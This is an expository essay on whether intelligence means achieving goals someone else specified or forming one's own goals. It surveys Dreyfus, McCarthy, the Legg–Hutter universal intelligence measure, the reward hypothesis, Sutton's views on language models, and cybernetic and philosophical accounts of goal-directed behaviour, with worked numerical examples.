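# Seeking goals and achieving goals: can a rule-following algorithm find its way without being given a goal?

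## The two views and the terms they use

Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about how intelligence relates to goals. Some think intelligence is skill at reaching goals, wherever the goals come from. Others think much of intelligence lies in working out which goals to pursue, and that a computer program, which follows rules people gave it, cannot do this.

A hungry fox wanders into a valley it has never seen, without a map or a particular destination. It follows a smell, loses it, digs up a few beetles and ends up eating fallen plums it had not been looking for. A route-planning program on a phone has a map of the same valley and a destination that the user has typed in. It compares the possible roads and returns the shortest one. The program is better than the fox at finding a route between any two given places, but it does nothing until someone enters a destination.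 The two views differ over whether this need to be given a goal counts against the program's intelligence or only describes how people use it.

On the goal-achieving view, intelligence is the ability to achieve specified goals, whatever they are. A specified goal is one fixed before the behaviour starts: an end state such as being at the station, a reward, or a score to maximise. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) includes several versions of this view, such as the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The view is attractive because it applies one standard to a mouse, a person and a program, without requiring anyone to decide which goals are worth having. It also treats intelligence as more than following a known path, since *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* ties it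 to success across situations that nobody could wholly anticipate. Some biologists describe intelligence similarly. Teresa Guillamón Vivancos, a neuroscientist interviewed by Cashin-Garbutt and Kim (2023) for *How do you define intelligence in the context of behaviour?*, described it as optimising one's interactions with the world to achieve a certain goal. The fox fits this account too, because its goal is to stay fed, and it is intelligent to the extent that it would manage this in many different valleys.

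On the goal-seeking view, intelligence includes finding out what to aim at along the way, and programmed rules alone cannot do this. The nearest thing to a classic statement of the view is *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Dreyfus wrote that people can find their way about in the world because their own needs and activities have organised it. He drew on Satosi Watanabe, a researcher on pattern recognition, who had written that "a man has values while a machine has objectives". Watanabe thought that a machine can pursue an objective just as a man can once somebody sets it, but that it could never get at the source of the objective. A machine that performs brilliantly at a set task is therefore not a counterexample to the goal-seeking view.

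The goal-seeking view makes one claim about what intelligence is and another about what rules can do, and a person can accept one without the other. For example, in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) treat choosing one's own tasks as a real step beyond solving given ones, but they see no reason why a program could not learn to do it.

### The goal-seeking argument

No single author seems to have set out the case for the goal-seeking view as a chain of premises. The parts come from several writers, some of whom would not accept the whole argument. In the version below, an algorithm is a finite set of exact instructions that a machine can carry out step by step.

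1. Animals do not have all their goals fixed in advance; they find some of them on the way.
2. An algorithm does only what its rules determine.
3. Such rules cannot by themselves supply goals that nobody put in.
4. Intelligence requires finding goals.
5. So algorithms alone are not intelligent in this sense.

The conclusion follows from premises 3 and 4 alone. Premise 2 is meant as a reason to believe premise 3. Premise 1 is similarly meant to support premise 4, because it would be odd to require everything intelligent to find a goal if no animal ever found one.

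Dreyfus gives the fullest defence of premise 1. He says that a person who feels a need does not at first know what would meet it. The person searches until something brings relief, and that thing then seems to have been what was needed all along. Dreyfus calls this "creative discovery", a term he borrows from the philosopher Samuel Todes, and gives the example of falling in love, in which a man comes to need a particular woman only after he meets her. Dreyfus is describing human experience, however, and applying his account to foxes is a further step. A course description from The Open University sorts animal goals into levels, with the perpetuation of genes at the top, then survival, eating and drinking, and then getting food and drink. An animal's lowest-level goals may change from one minute to the next while its top-level goal stays the same, so whether its goals are "fixed in advance"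 depends on which level is meant.

Some animals also look as scripted as any program. *The Road to Wanting*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, retells an experiment by the naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre on a wasp that inspects her burrow before dragging a cricket inside. Whenever Fabre moved the cricket during the inspection, the wasp brought it back and inspected the burrow again, and he reported forty repetitions. In another colony of the same species, a wasp seemed to catch on after two or three. Premise 1 says only that *some* goals are open, so the first wasp does not refute it, but her behavior is a reason not to assume that every animal is flexible.

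Most of the recent writing concerns premise 3, but much of it supports a weaker claim. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) uses the term "proxy teleology" for the usual arrangement in machine learning, where a human supplies the task, score or prompt and the system works within it. But it also proposes a formal architecture in which the system would select its own successor purposes, so its criticism applies to present systems, not to formal rules as such. *Human Goals Are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) grants that AI systems can identify goals as well as pursue them, but argues that they still depend on human goals built into their design. A program could depend on human goals in this way and still arrive at a goal no human had thought of. Two biological arguments come closer to supporting the full premise. Noble and Noble (2025), in *Could Artificial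 Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent*, argue that organisms harness chance to produce new goal-directed behaviour, and that algorithms cannot replicate this even when they use random numbers. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, traces the ability to set goals to the way organisms make and maintain themselves.

Daeyeol Lee, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, is the obvious person to cite for premise 4. The Next Web's *AI must have its own goals to be truly intelligent* (2021), a review of his book, quotes him as saying that present AI is not truly intelligent because humans choose the problems it solves. But Lee requires an intelligent thing to *have* its own goals, which is different from finding new ones. He defines intelligence as solving complex problems for the sake of self-replication, and bacteria meet that definition even though their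 genes completely control their behaviour. Someone who holds the goal-achieving view will reject premise 4 and say that a goal's origin doesn't affect how intelligently anything pursues it.

### Algorithm, reward and policy in a small example

Premises 2 and 3 both depend on how one separates what people put into a program from what the program works out. In a simple example, a simulated animal moves along a corridor of four squares, A, B, C and D. It starts at A, and there is food at D. At each step it moves left or right, but moving left at A leaves it where it was. It loses 1 point for every step, including the last, and gains 10 points for reaching D, where the run ends.

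The *reward* is the number the program receives after each step, which is −1 for an ordinary step and +9 for the last one. The *objective function* is the quantity that people build or train a program to maximize or minimize. Here it is the expected total reward of a run. Walking straight to the food gives −1 − 1 + 9 = 7. An animal that goes back from B to A once before walking on takes five steps and gets 5.

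A *policy* is the mapping from what an agent has observed to what it does next. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a set of online notes, writes it as π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. Our animal might begin with a policy of moving left or right with probability one half in every square. *Learning* means changing the policy through experience. One common method keeps an estimate, for each move in each square, of the points still to come. All the estimates start at 0, and after every move the program revises the one it has just used:

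new estimate = old estimate + ½ × (reward + best estimate in the next square − old estimate)

The program usually takes the move with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one. Suppose it happens to go straight to the food on the first run. The estimate for moving right from C becomes ½ × 9 = 4.5, while those for moving right from A and from B become −0.5. The next time the program moves right from B, the revision includes the new estimate for C, so the estimate for B rises to −0.5 + ½ × (−1 + 4.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. After many runs the estimates for moving right settle near 9 at C, 8 at B and 7 at A, and the policy has become "go right". The algorithm is the full list of instructions that produces these results, including the revision rule.

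Nobody wrote "go right" into the program, though somebody did assign the 10 points to D. If the points were at A and the animal started at D, the same algorithm would learn "go left" just as readily. A defender of premise 3 sees every learning program as a larger version of this corridor, in which the program learns the policy but a person supplies the reward. An opponent will ask what happens when the reward is very general, such as points for reaching any square the animal has not visited before, and whether anyone really "put in" the particular aims that such a program picks up.

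### Finding a route, finding a target, forming a goal

*A Theory of Intelligences* (2023) points out that definitions of intelligence run into difficulty over how much weight to give to inventing, choosing or being confronted with a goal, and how much to working out the path to it and reaching it. Separating three activities that are all called "finding one's way" helps clarify the present dispute.

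Finding a route means working out how to reach a known destination. A fox going home to its den finds the river in flood and has to look for another crossing. The phone program solves the same sort of problem with a map, but programs can also solve it without one. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding assistants control of a simulated body on an island new to the assistants. One assistant tried to reach the island's highest point, called the Spire, and failed. It reached the top an hour later, after discovering that it could set down a rock and use it to gain height. One assistant wrote instructions for the climb in ten numbered steps.

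Finding a target is a different problem, in which the criterion for success is settled but the thing or place that meets it is unknown. The hungry fox faces this problem when any food will do, and so does a bacterium that swims up a nutrient gradient. A machine faces it when it searches a landscape for the highest point and can measure only one spot at a time. The programmer has specified height as the criterion but doesn't know where the summit is. The corridor program faced the same problem before it first reached D by chance.

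What would count as success is open only while an agent is forming a goal. A fox cub at play shakes a stick, drops it and pounces on it from behind a tussock, and nothing outside the play determines whether this went well. In the machine case, which comes from the same island, Cloos and colleagues started thirteen agents with the word "Begin", gave them no task or score, and let each run for thirty hours. One agent decided to spell its name in blocks. Another set out to place a cube on top of each of the island's eleven mesas within one session, which it called the Grand Slam. These look like goals that nobody specified, though a file described each agent as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring, and the underlying model had learned from a lot of human writing about games and feats.

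The earlier experiment by Nachkov and colleagues shows more clearly how much a program's "own" goals can owe to its training. They told an agent built on a small language model to propose its own tasks. Without supervision, it started writing a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs to test for perfect squares, all common exercises in the text such models learn from. The researchers add that an agent's goals always stay within limits set by its implementation and its prompt, however vague the prompt is. This also applies to the island agents, although they were far more inventive.

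"Without a fixed goal" can describe any of these activities. If the fox crossed the valley without a fixed goal, it may have been going home by no planned path, looking for food with no particular meal in mind, or not trying to bring about anything at all. The numbered argument also depends on what "finding goals" means. If it means finding targets, premise 1 is true of every foraging animal, but premise 3 looks false, because the corridor program finds the food square without being told where to look. If it means forming goals, premise 3 is a serious claim, but premise 1 needs better evidence than a fox that comes across some plums. The argument goes wrong if it uses foraging as evidence for premise 1 while premise 3 is about forming goals.

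### Two uses of "goal-seeking"

Engineers have long used "goal-seeking" for machines whose goals somebody else has set, so the word alone does not distinguish the two views. Cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines that took shape in the 1940s, made a different distinction. According to an essay on the website abstractmachine, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow argued in 1943 that a bullet, a torpedo and a cat all head for an end, but only the torpedo and the cat do so purposefully. Unlike a bullet, a homing torpedo picks up signals from its target and uses them to correct its course. A thermostat passes the same test, since it compares the temperature of the room with a setting that somebody in the house chose and switches the heating on or off to close the gap.

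Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI to which the corridor program belongs, uses the term in a similar way. In its textbooks, a goal-seeking agent is one with an explicit goal from the outset. This usage rests on the "reward hypothesis" that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal that the agent receives. *Reinforcement Learning*, another set of online notes, quotes this hypothesis as a core axiom of the field. In this vocabulary, the corridor program is goal-seeking from its first step, before it has learned anything. An engineer who says that a thermostat seeks a goal may therefore agree on every fact about the thermostat with a philosopher who says that no program seeks goals. The engineer means that the device keeps moving towards a goal it has been given, while the philosopher, whose usage gives the goal-seeking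 view its name, means finding out what to aim at.

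## Intelligence as the ability to achieve specified goals

In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver, a program that starts from a present situation, a desired situation and a list of possible operations. The program picks out a difference between the two situations and looks for an operation that would reduce it. If something prevents that operation, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal. Newell and Simon illustrated the method with a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. His car would cover the distance, but it needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, so he has to contact the shop, and for that he needs a telephone. The method produced the goal of finding a telephone without anyone specifying it, but that goal is worth pursuing only because of the trip to school.

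*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) quotes a more general description of intelligence from Newell and Simon (1976). It covers any behaviour that suits a system's ends and adapts to what the environment demands, within some limits of speed and complexity. It does not restrict what the ends are or who chose them.

McCarthy, in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and added that people, many animals and some machines have it in varying kinds and degrees. The online essay *playing taboo with intelligence* gives the example of someone who receives ten billion dollars from Bill Gates. That person can now achieve far more but is no more intelligent, and McCarthy's definition accounts for this because money is not computation. McCarthy said that nobody yet had a solid definition that did not depend on human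 intelligence, because researchers could not say in general which computational procedures to call intelligent.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls this way of thinking the "standard model" in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). On the standard model, a machine is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives, and engineers build a machine that optimises, give it an objective and set it going. Russell thinks this is dangerous, since a very capable machine with a badly written objective could do great harm. He would rather have machines that are unsure what people want and learn it from how people behave. The designers of such a machine would still have settled its criterion for success, which is to satisfy human preferences. The machine would find its target along the way, much as the goal-seeking view describes, but it would not form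 a goal.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, considered how to tell whether something has a goal, which McCarthy's definition leaves open. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton* summarises Sutton's 2016 post *The Definition of Intelligence*, which borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that having a goal depends partly on the observer. Someone living in a house does best to think of the thermostat as trying to keep a certain temperature, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its parts. mkschleg, in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, reports that a 2020 paper by Sutton adds a second sentence to McCarthy's definition, to the effect that we understand a goal-achieving system more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. On this account, too, whether a system has a goal doesn't depend on where the goal came from.

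### Why the view appeals to people who compare minds

Researchers who want to compare a crow, a child and a chess program need a notion of intelligence that doesn't settle the result in advance. Coelho Mollo, in *Intelligent Behaviour*, says it should not favour any species, any kind of internal mechanism, or living things over manufactured ones. He concludes that it should concern behaviour alone. On his account, an intelligent system often enough behaves in ways that are general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive. This is looser than a strict definition, and he accepts that it leaves borderline cases, but researchers can observe the behaviour it describes.

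Coelho Mollo also describes goal-directedness, as existing definitions tend to present it, as "forming and pursuing goals appropriate to the circumstances". His own account leaves out the forming of goals and describes goal-directedness as behaviour that is appropriate in light of goals the system plausibly possesses. An observer can often check whether behaviour suits a goal, but it is much harder to tell whether the animal or machine formed the goal itself.

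A behavioural notion of intelligence also avoids claims about inner life. The philosopher John Searle argued that a system could appear intelligent without understanding anything. Legg and Hutter reply that if understanding affects performance in some well-defined situation, a broad enough measure of performance will partly reflect it, and if it has no measurable effect, it doesn't matter for their purposes. They say the same about consciousness, creativity and emotion. They don't deny that these things exist, and they expect that creativity, suitably defined, would help an agent adapt to difficult environments.

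### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter begin with an informal definition, on which intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turn each part of it into mathematics:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- Υ(π), pronounced "upsilon of pi", is the agent's universal intelligence.
- π is the agent. Only its policy matters, that is, how the history of what it has observed, done and received affects what it does next.
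- μ is one environment, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment receives. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
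- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.

Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are 2^(−3) = 0.125 and 2^(−5) = 0.03125. Agent A scores 0.8 in the simpler environment and 0.2 in the more complex one, while agent B scores 0.4 and 1.0.

| | Simpler environment | More complex environment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
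| Agent A | 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.1 | 0.03125 × 0.2 = 0.00625 | 0.10625 |
| Agent B | 0.125 × 0.4 = 0.05 | 0.03125 × 1.0 = 0.03125 | 0.08125 |

A scores higher, although B would have won by 0.7 to 0.5 on an unweighted average. Legg and Hutter weight the environments because an infinite number of them cannot all count equally, and because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. An intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 will say 10, even though a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. Because simple environments get more weight, agents that also prefer the simpler explanation do better on average.

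The measure ranks some familiar programs sensibly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would do extremely well in one fairly complex environment and badly nearly everywhere else, so its total score would be very low. Legg and Hutter place it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward and usually repeats the best one, because that learner can pick up simple regularities in almost any environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's, ranks highest. It weighs every possible environment and always takes the action with the greatest expected future reward, but no computer could run it. Legg and Hutter do not know where humans would rank, since much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses.

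### Where the reward comes from

Legg and Hutter considered building a goal into each agent, but that would have limited each agent to one goal. They also considered telling the agent what to do, but that would have required it to understand language, and even dogs and cats are hard to instruct that way. Instead, like animal trainers, they used a reward to indicate how well things are going. In the formula, the reward is part of what the environment, μ, sends to the agent, so whoever specifies the environment also specifies the goal.

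This leaves the agent much to find out, since nobody tells it what earns reward. They acknowledge that tests of this kind mix two abilities, solving a task and working out what the task is. The program in the corridor had to do both, since it had no information about the food at D until it got there. To have high universal intelligence, an agent must therefore be good at finding targets in many unfamiliar settings. An advocate of the goal-achieving view can fairly say that the measure already covers much of what people admire in a foraging fox.

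Legg and Hutter's definition does not cover forming a goal. What counts as success is part of the environment, μ, before the agent acts, and the formula has no term for where that criterion came from. Two agents that behave identically get the same score, even if one of them arrived at its own aims. Legg and Hutter admit that this is a simplification. They say that a reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, and that in humans this interpretation happens internally, as when a hot object causes pain. A more accurate model would have a goal system separate from both the agent and the environment, but for convenience they include it in the environment. They do not give the agent control of it because a perfect agent would then award itself the maximum reward all the time, which they compare to taking drugs.

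That is a real difficulty for measuring goal-forming. If an agent can choose what counts as success, it can choose something trivial, and we then learn nothing from its success. But this only shows that goal-forming needs a different kind of test. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent with no objective might be intelligent in an abstract sense, though its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, depends on a similar separation between ability and aims.

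### Objections to the measure

The complexity of an environment depends on the computer used to describe it, because a description that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Legg and Hutter call this computer the reference machine. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running a translation program, so switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. But a few bits can be enough to change the ranking. If the first environment in the example takes 5 bits on another reference machine and the second takes 3, A's total becomes 0.03125 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.05, and B's becomes 0.03125 × 0.4 + 0.125 × 1.0 = 0.1375. B now ranks as the more intelligent agent, although neither agent has changed.

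They reply that one can insist on a simple reference machine, and they expect the choice to matter little for highly capable agents, but they concede that nobody has found an elegant solution. Jan Leike and Hutter later showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the problem is worse than this suggests, because for any agent a computer could run, some reference machine gives it a score close to the maximum. Insisting on a simple machine still rules out the most contrived cases, but somebody has to decide what counts as simple, and the claim to a single objective scale is hard to maintain.

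The measure also cannot be calculated exactly. To know that a program is the shortest one producing some result, we would need to know what all the shorter programs eventually produce, and there is no general way to tell which of them will ever finish. Legg and Hutter answer that a definition need not be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, and although nobody can check for every regularity, in practice people test for many of them. Similarly, a practical test of intelligence could sample environments and replace K with a computable quantity that also counts a program's running time. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test does something like this for letter series. One of its easier questions is a, d, g, j, where the answer is m, and its results with human subjects look reasonable. But the people taking it only fill in missing letters, and their answers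 do not affect what they see next, whereas Legg and Hutter want tests in which an agent has to interact with its environment. Their reply therefore preserves the formula as an ideal, but nobody can yet use it to measure an agent's intelligence.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, made a more basic objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce as much skill as they like by adding built-in knowledge or training data. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills across a range of tasks, taking into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the tasks differ from that experience. By this definition, if two programs start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a game, one that needed a hundred matches is more intelligent than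 one that needed ten million.

Legg and Hutter partly answer this. Their measure already reflects how quickly an agent learns from experience, because a slow learner misses out on reward in the meantime. They refuse to count computing power because a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Neither point addresses built-in knowledge. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that only looks up a stored response to each possible input, and Legg and Hutter accept that it would score highly if it worked in enough environments. Coelho Mollo replies to Block that the laws of nature rule out a lookup table that large, and he doubts that intuitions about it should carry much weight. But Chollet doesn't need such an extreme case, since ordinary programs can also owe much of their skill to what their developers put in.

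One can hold the goal-achieving view without agreeing with Legg and Hutter here. McCarthy complained that chess programs reached grandmaster level by substituting large amounts of computation for understanding. *playing taboo with intelligence* proposes dividing an agent's ability to achieve its goals by the resources it uses, and Bennett (2025), in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, compares definitions and settles on adaptation. Chollet's alternative also leaves the choice of goal to someone else. In ARC, the test he designed, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The solver must discover what the task is, but the puzzle's designer has already decided which answer is correct.

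### Can every goal be a reward?

The reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising an expected sum of rewards. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, combine it with McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of achieving goals. If both hold, completely solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, propose a related hypothesis, that intelligence and the abilities associated with it serve to maximise reward. In one of their examples, a squirrel trying to avoid hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about the location, so maximising a single simple reward may require perception, memory and social skill.

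This claim is about what a reward can produce, and it leaves open where the reward comes from. In engineering, as *Reinforcement Learning* explains, the user defines the reward function to encourage the behaviour they want. A squirrel has no user to define its reward. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) suggests that, if the hypothesis holds for people, evolution shaped the reward signals in our bodies over millions of years, though it isn't obvious on what basis the body generates them. The goal-achieving view can treat evolution as the source of the goal, but then "specified" no longer implies that anybody specified it.

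The reward hypothesis is also true in an uninteresting sense. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that if the goal is just to follow a particular policy that always gives the same action in the same state, we can assign +1 to every action that matches the policy and −1 to every other action. Because a reward of this kind can be fitted to a great deal of behaviour after the fact, it cannot show that the behaviour began with a specified goal. It also reduces intelligence to little more than carrying out the policy.

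Bowling and colleagues test a more demanding version. They treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories, where a history is everything an agent observes and does, and also of gambles between histories. They then ask when a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action can reproduce the ranking. Their theorem states that it can do so if and only if the ranking meets five conditions. The first four are the standard axioms of rational choice:

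- Completeness: any two options either rank one above the other or tie.
- Transitivity: preferences never go round in a circle.
- Independence: if an apple is better than a banana, then a coin flip between an apple and chocolate is better than the same flip between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

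The fifth condition, which they introduce, concerns time: putting the same first step before two futures may shrink the difference in value between them but must not reverse it. Suppose a robot passes through two rooms, and its owner wants it to turn in a different direction in each but doesn't care which direction comes first. In the second room, turning right must earn more than turning left if the robot first turned left, and less if it first turned right. No single pair of rewards for the second room can satisfy both demands, so a reward of this simple kind cannot express the goal, even though the goal is clear. The problem is easily fixed by including a record of the robot's first turn in what it observes.

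Other failures are harder to repair. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) question whether completeness is always appropriate, because people may have no common scale for comparing a walk on the beach with eating breakfast, or happiness with justice. Having no ranking is different from thinking the two equally good. They also note that the independence condition excludes some risk-sensitive goals. They keep rewards but want researchers to consider other ways of describing goals, including open-ended ones. They also want researchers to study learning as continual adaptation, as well as the search for a solution after which learning can stop.

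Completeness also matters for forming a goal, because the theorem requires a ranking that already exists, whether it belongs to the agent or to its designer. An agent that has not yet settled what would count as success may have nothing definite to turn into a reward. A defender of the reward hypothesis can answer that the agent already has a more general ranking, such as one based on pleasure or survival, and settles on new aims in order to do well by that ranking. That may be right, but the theorem assumes this about animals and people and does not prove it.

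### Sutton on language models

In September 2025 Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that having a goal is the essence of intelligence, and that large language models have no substantial goal. Developers first train these models to predict the next word in existing text. Sutton said this does not count as a goal because the prediction does not change the world, and because the model gets no signal in ordinary use about whether its output was right.

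Patel replied that developers also train the models with rewards, for instance on mathematical problems, so a model does have the goal of getting the answer right. Sutton agreed that a system could have the goal of finding a proof, but he thought mathematics was a special case, because working out the consequences of assumptions is unlike learning how the physical world responds to one's actions. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, objected to Sutton's comparison with animals. A zebra can run soon after birth, so evolution has already given it a great deal, and Karpathy suggested that training on text is a rough practical substitute for that inheritance.

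Sutton's own account of goals makes his claim hard to defend when it is applied to every language model. One of the agents on the simulated island set out to place a cube on each of eleven mesas. Knowing this plan would help someone predict its next move more than studying the numbers inside the model would. Sutton's test is whether a system is better understood through outcomes than through mechanisms, and by that test the agent had a goal, at least for the session. He could still object that it did not go on learning from its successes and failures, but that objection is about how it learns.

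Sutton's complaint also differs from Dreyfus's. Sutton wants machines that learn by acting on the world and receiving a reward, and he does not mind if an engineer writes the reward. Dreyfus would say that such a machine still has only an objective that somebody else set.

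## What makes behaviour goal-directed

Sutton and Dreyfus disagree about where a goal has to come from, but both assume that we can tell when something has one, which is difficult. A stone rolling downhill reaches the bottom at least as reliably as a fox returns to its den, yet hardly anyone would say that the stone was trying to get there.

### Purpose as feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to describe the difference by looking only at what goes into an object and what comes out. The essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's work on a wartime device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it, according to Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. The essay defines behaviour as purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object stands in a definite relation in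 space or time to another object or event.

The three thought that only some machines are purposeful. People build clocks for a purpose, but a clock's movement isn't heading for any final condition. A gun doesn't qualify either, because a person can just as well fire it at random. The homing torpedo differs from both because it uses negative feedback. Its current error, meaning how far it is from where it should be, controls what it does next. The feedback is negative because it works against the error.

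Thermostats are the easiest case to follow, though the essay does not mention them. Suppose somebody sets the dial to 20 degrees in a room that is at 17.

1. Inside the thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as the temperature changes.
2. At 17 degrees the strip touches a contact and completes a circuit, which switches the boiler on.
3. The room warms up and the strip bends away. Slightly above 20 degrees it breaks the circuit and the boiler stops.
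4. The room cools until, slightly below 20 degrees, the strip touches the contact again.

The boiler's heat changes the temperature that the thermostat measures, so the process is a loop. If someone opens a window, the boiler runs longer, even though the thermostat cannot detect windows.

A simple homing torpedo might have an underwater microphone on each side of its nose. When the target's engines sound louder on the left, the rudder turns the torpedo left. As the torpedo turns, the difference in loudness shrinks and the rudder straightens. If the target changes course, the difference returns and the rudder turns the torpedo again.

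Feedback can also increase the error. Suppose the torpedo is pointing 10 degrees to one side of its target. If each correction removes half of the error, the error falls to 5 degrees, then to 2.5. But if each correction is two and a half times the error, the torpedo swings to 15 degrees on the other side, then 22.5 degrees back, then 33.75, and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues described this swinging in an imaginary light-seeking machine and compared it to a symptom of damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When a patient with this damage lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this feedback. The theory was attractive because one analysis covered both a machine and a patient.

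The essay is less clear about whether purpose always needs feedback. It says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need it, but counts a snake's strike as purposeful even though the strike is too fast for any signal from the frog to correct it. It also ranks feedback by how well it predicts. An amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to, while a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be. These are differences in skill at reaching a goal, and the ranking doesn't explain how the cat or the torpedo came to have one.

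### Persistence and plasticity

Later writers wanted a test that did not depend on one kind of mechanism. As Tugby explains in *Teleology* (2024), Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel settled on two features of behaviour. *Persistence* means the system corrects for disturbances and keeps heading for the same end. *Plasticity* means it can reach that end by different paths or from different starting points. Nagel's standard example was the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90 per cent because the kidneys, muscles and skin adjust whenever a person drinks a lot or sweats.

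Nagel also gave a more exact version. Suppose a system is in its goal state, and one part changes in a way that would take it out of that state if the other parts stayed the same. The system is goal-directed if the other parts then change in ways that keep it in the goal state or bring it back. Goal-directedness comes in degrees, because some systems can compensate for more such changes than others.

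A thermostat passes this test, but a ball in a bowl seems to pass it too. The ball rolls back to the bottom if someone nudges it, and it gets there from any point on the side. To exclude the ball, Nagel added that the parts of the system must be able to vary independently. The governor on a steam engine meets this condition. Its arms spread as the engine speeds up, which cuts off some of the steam. If an engineer disconnects the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any position of the arms, so the two depend on each other only because of how the machine was built. The ball's position and the force pulling it back cannot vary independently, because the laws of motion fix one given the other. Another way to exclude the ball is to require negative feedback.

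Tugby asks why we shouldn't accept that the ball is goal-directed to a very small degree. The answer matters little to the dispute about intelligence, but Nagel's repair shows that he already knew which things he wanted to count as goal-directed and adjusted the definition to fit. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, questions whether Nagel was entitled to start from that judgement.

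Okasha also notes that the two criteria, persistence and plasticity, fit people rather badly. When an action fails, a person may try something else, but may also change goals or give up. This matters for the goal-seeking view because both criteria measure how well something sticks to an end. The hungry fox that abandoned a smell for some beetles, and later ate plums, scores poorly if its goal was whatever made the smell, and well if its goal was to stay fed. An animal still forming a goal would have no settled end to stick to, so a test based on these criteria could easily mistake it for one wandering at random.

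### The cat at the empty mousehole

Suppose a cat crouches in front of a mousehole, but the mouse died last week. The cat has no signals from a mouse to guide it and no alternative routes to one, and it cannot end up in any spatial relation to one. On the strictest reading of the feedback account, its behaviour therefore has no goal, although most people would say that it is trying to catch a mouse.

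The philosopher Richard Taylor raised this problem of the missing goal object in 1950, and Israel Scheffler and others developed it. It is more serious than the problem of the ball in the bowl because it affects central cases. Scientists may spend years looking for a chemical element that turns out not to exist, and a theory of goals that cannot explain their search is not much use. A related problem is that unsuccessful behaviour often fits several goals. Tugby gives the example of his baby son crying at night while both parents sleep through it. What happened doesn't show whether the baby wanted milk, play or a cuddle.

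One repair is to define the goal by what would have happened. Catching a mouse was the cat's goal because the cat would have pounced if a mouse had come out. Tugby discusses a similar case of Scheffler's, in which a dog trapped in a cave paws at the door. The dog's goal is to get out, so we expect it to leave if the door opens. But suppose it is freezing outside, and the dog would feel the cold and decide to stay. The test would then wrongly imply that the dog had not been trying to get out before the door opened. We could add that the dog must not change its goal, or that conditions must be ideal. The first addition uses the notion of a goal to define a goal, and the second probably does too, since we would have to know the dog's goal to know which conditions were ideal.

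For the other repair, the philosopher Frederick Adams proposed that a system with a goal contains a representation of it. The thermostat's dial represents 20 degrees even if the boiler is broken and the room never reaches that temperature, and presumably something in the cat's brain represents a mouse. Tugby doubts that a thermostat literally represents anything to itself. Okasha is more hopeful, and points out that cognitive scientists routinely describe representations that are not conscious.

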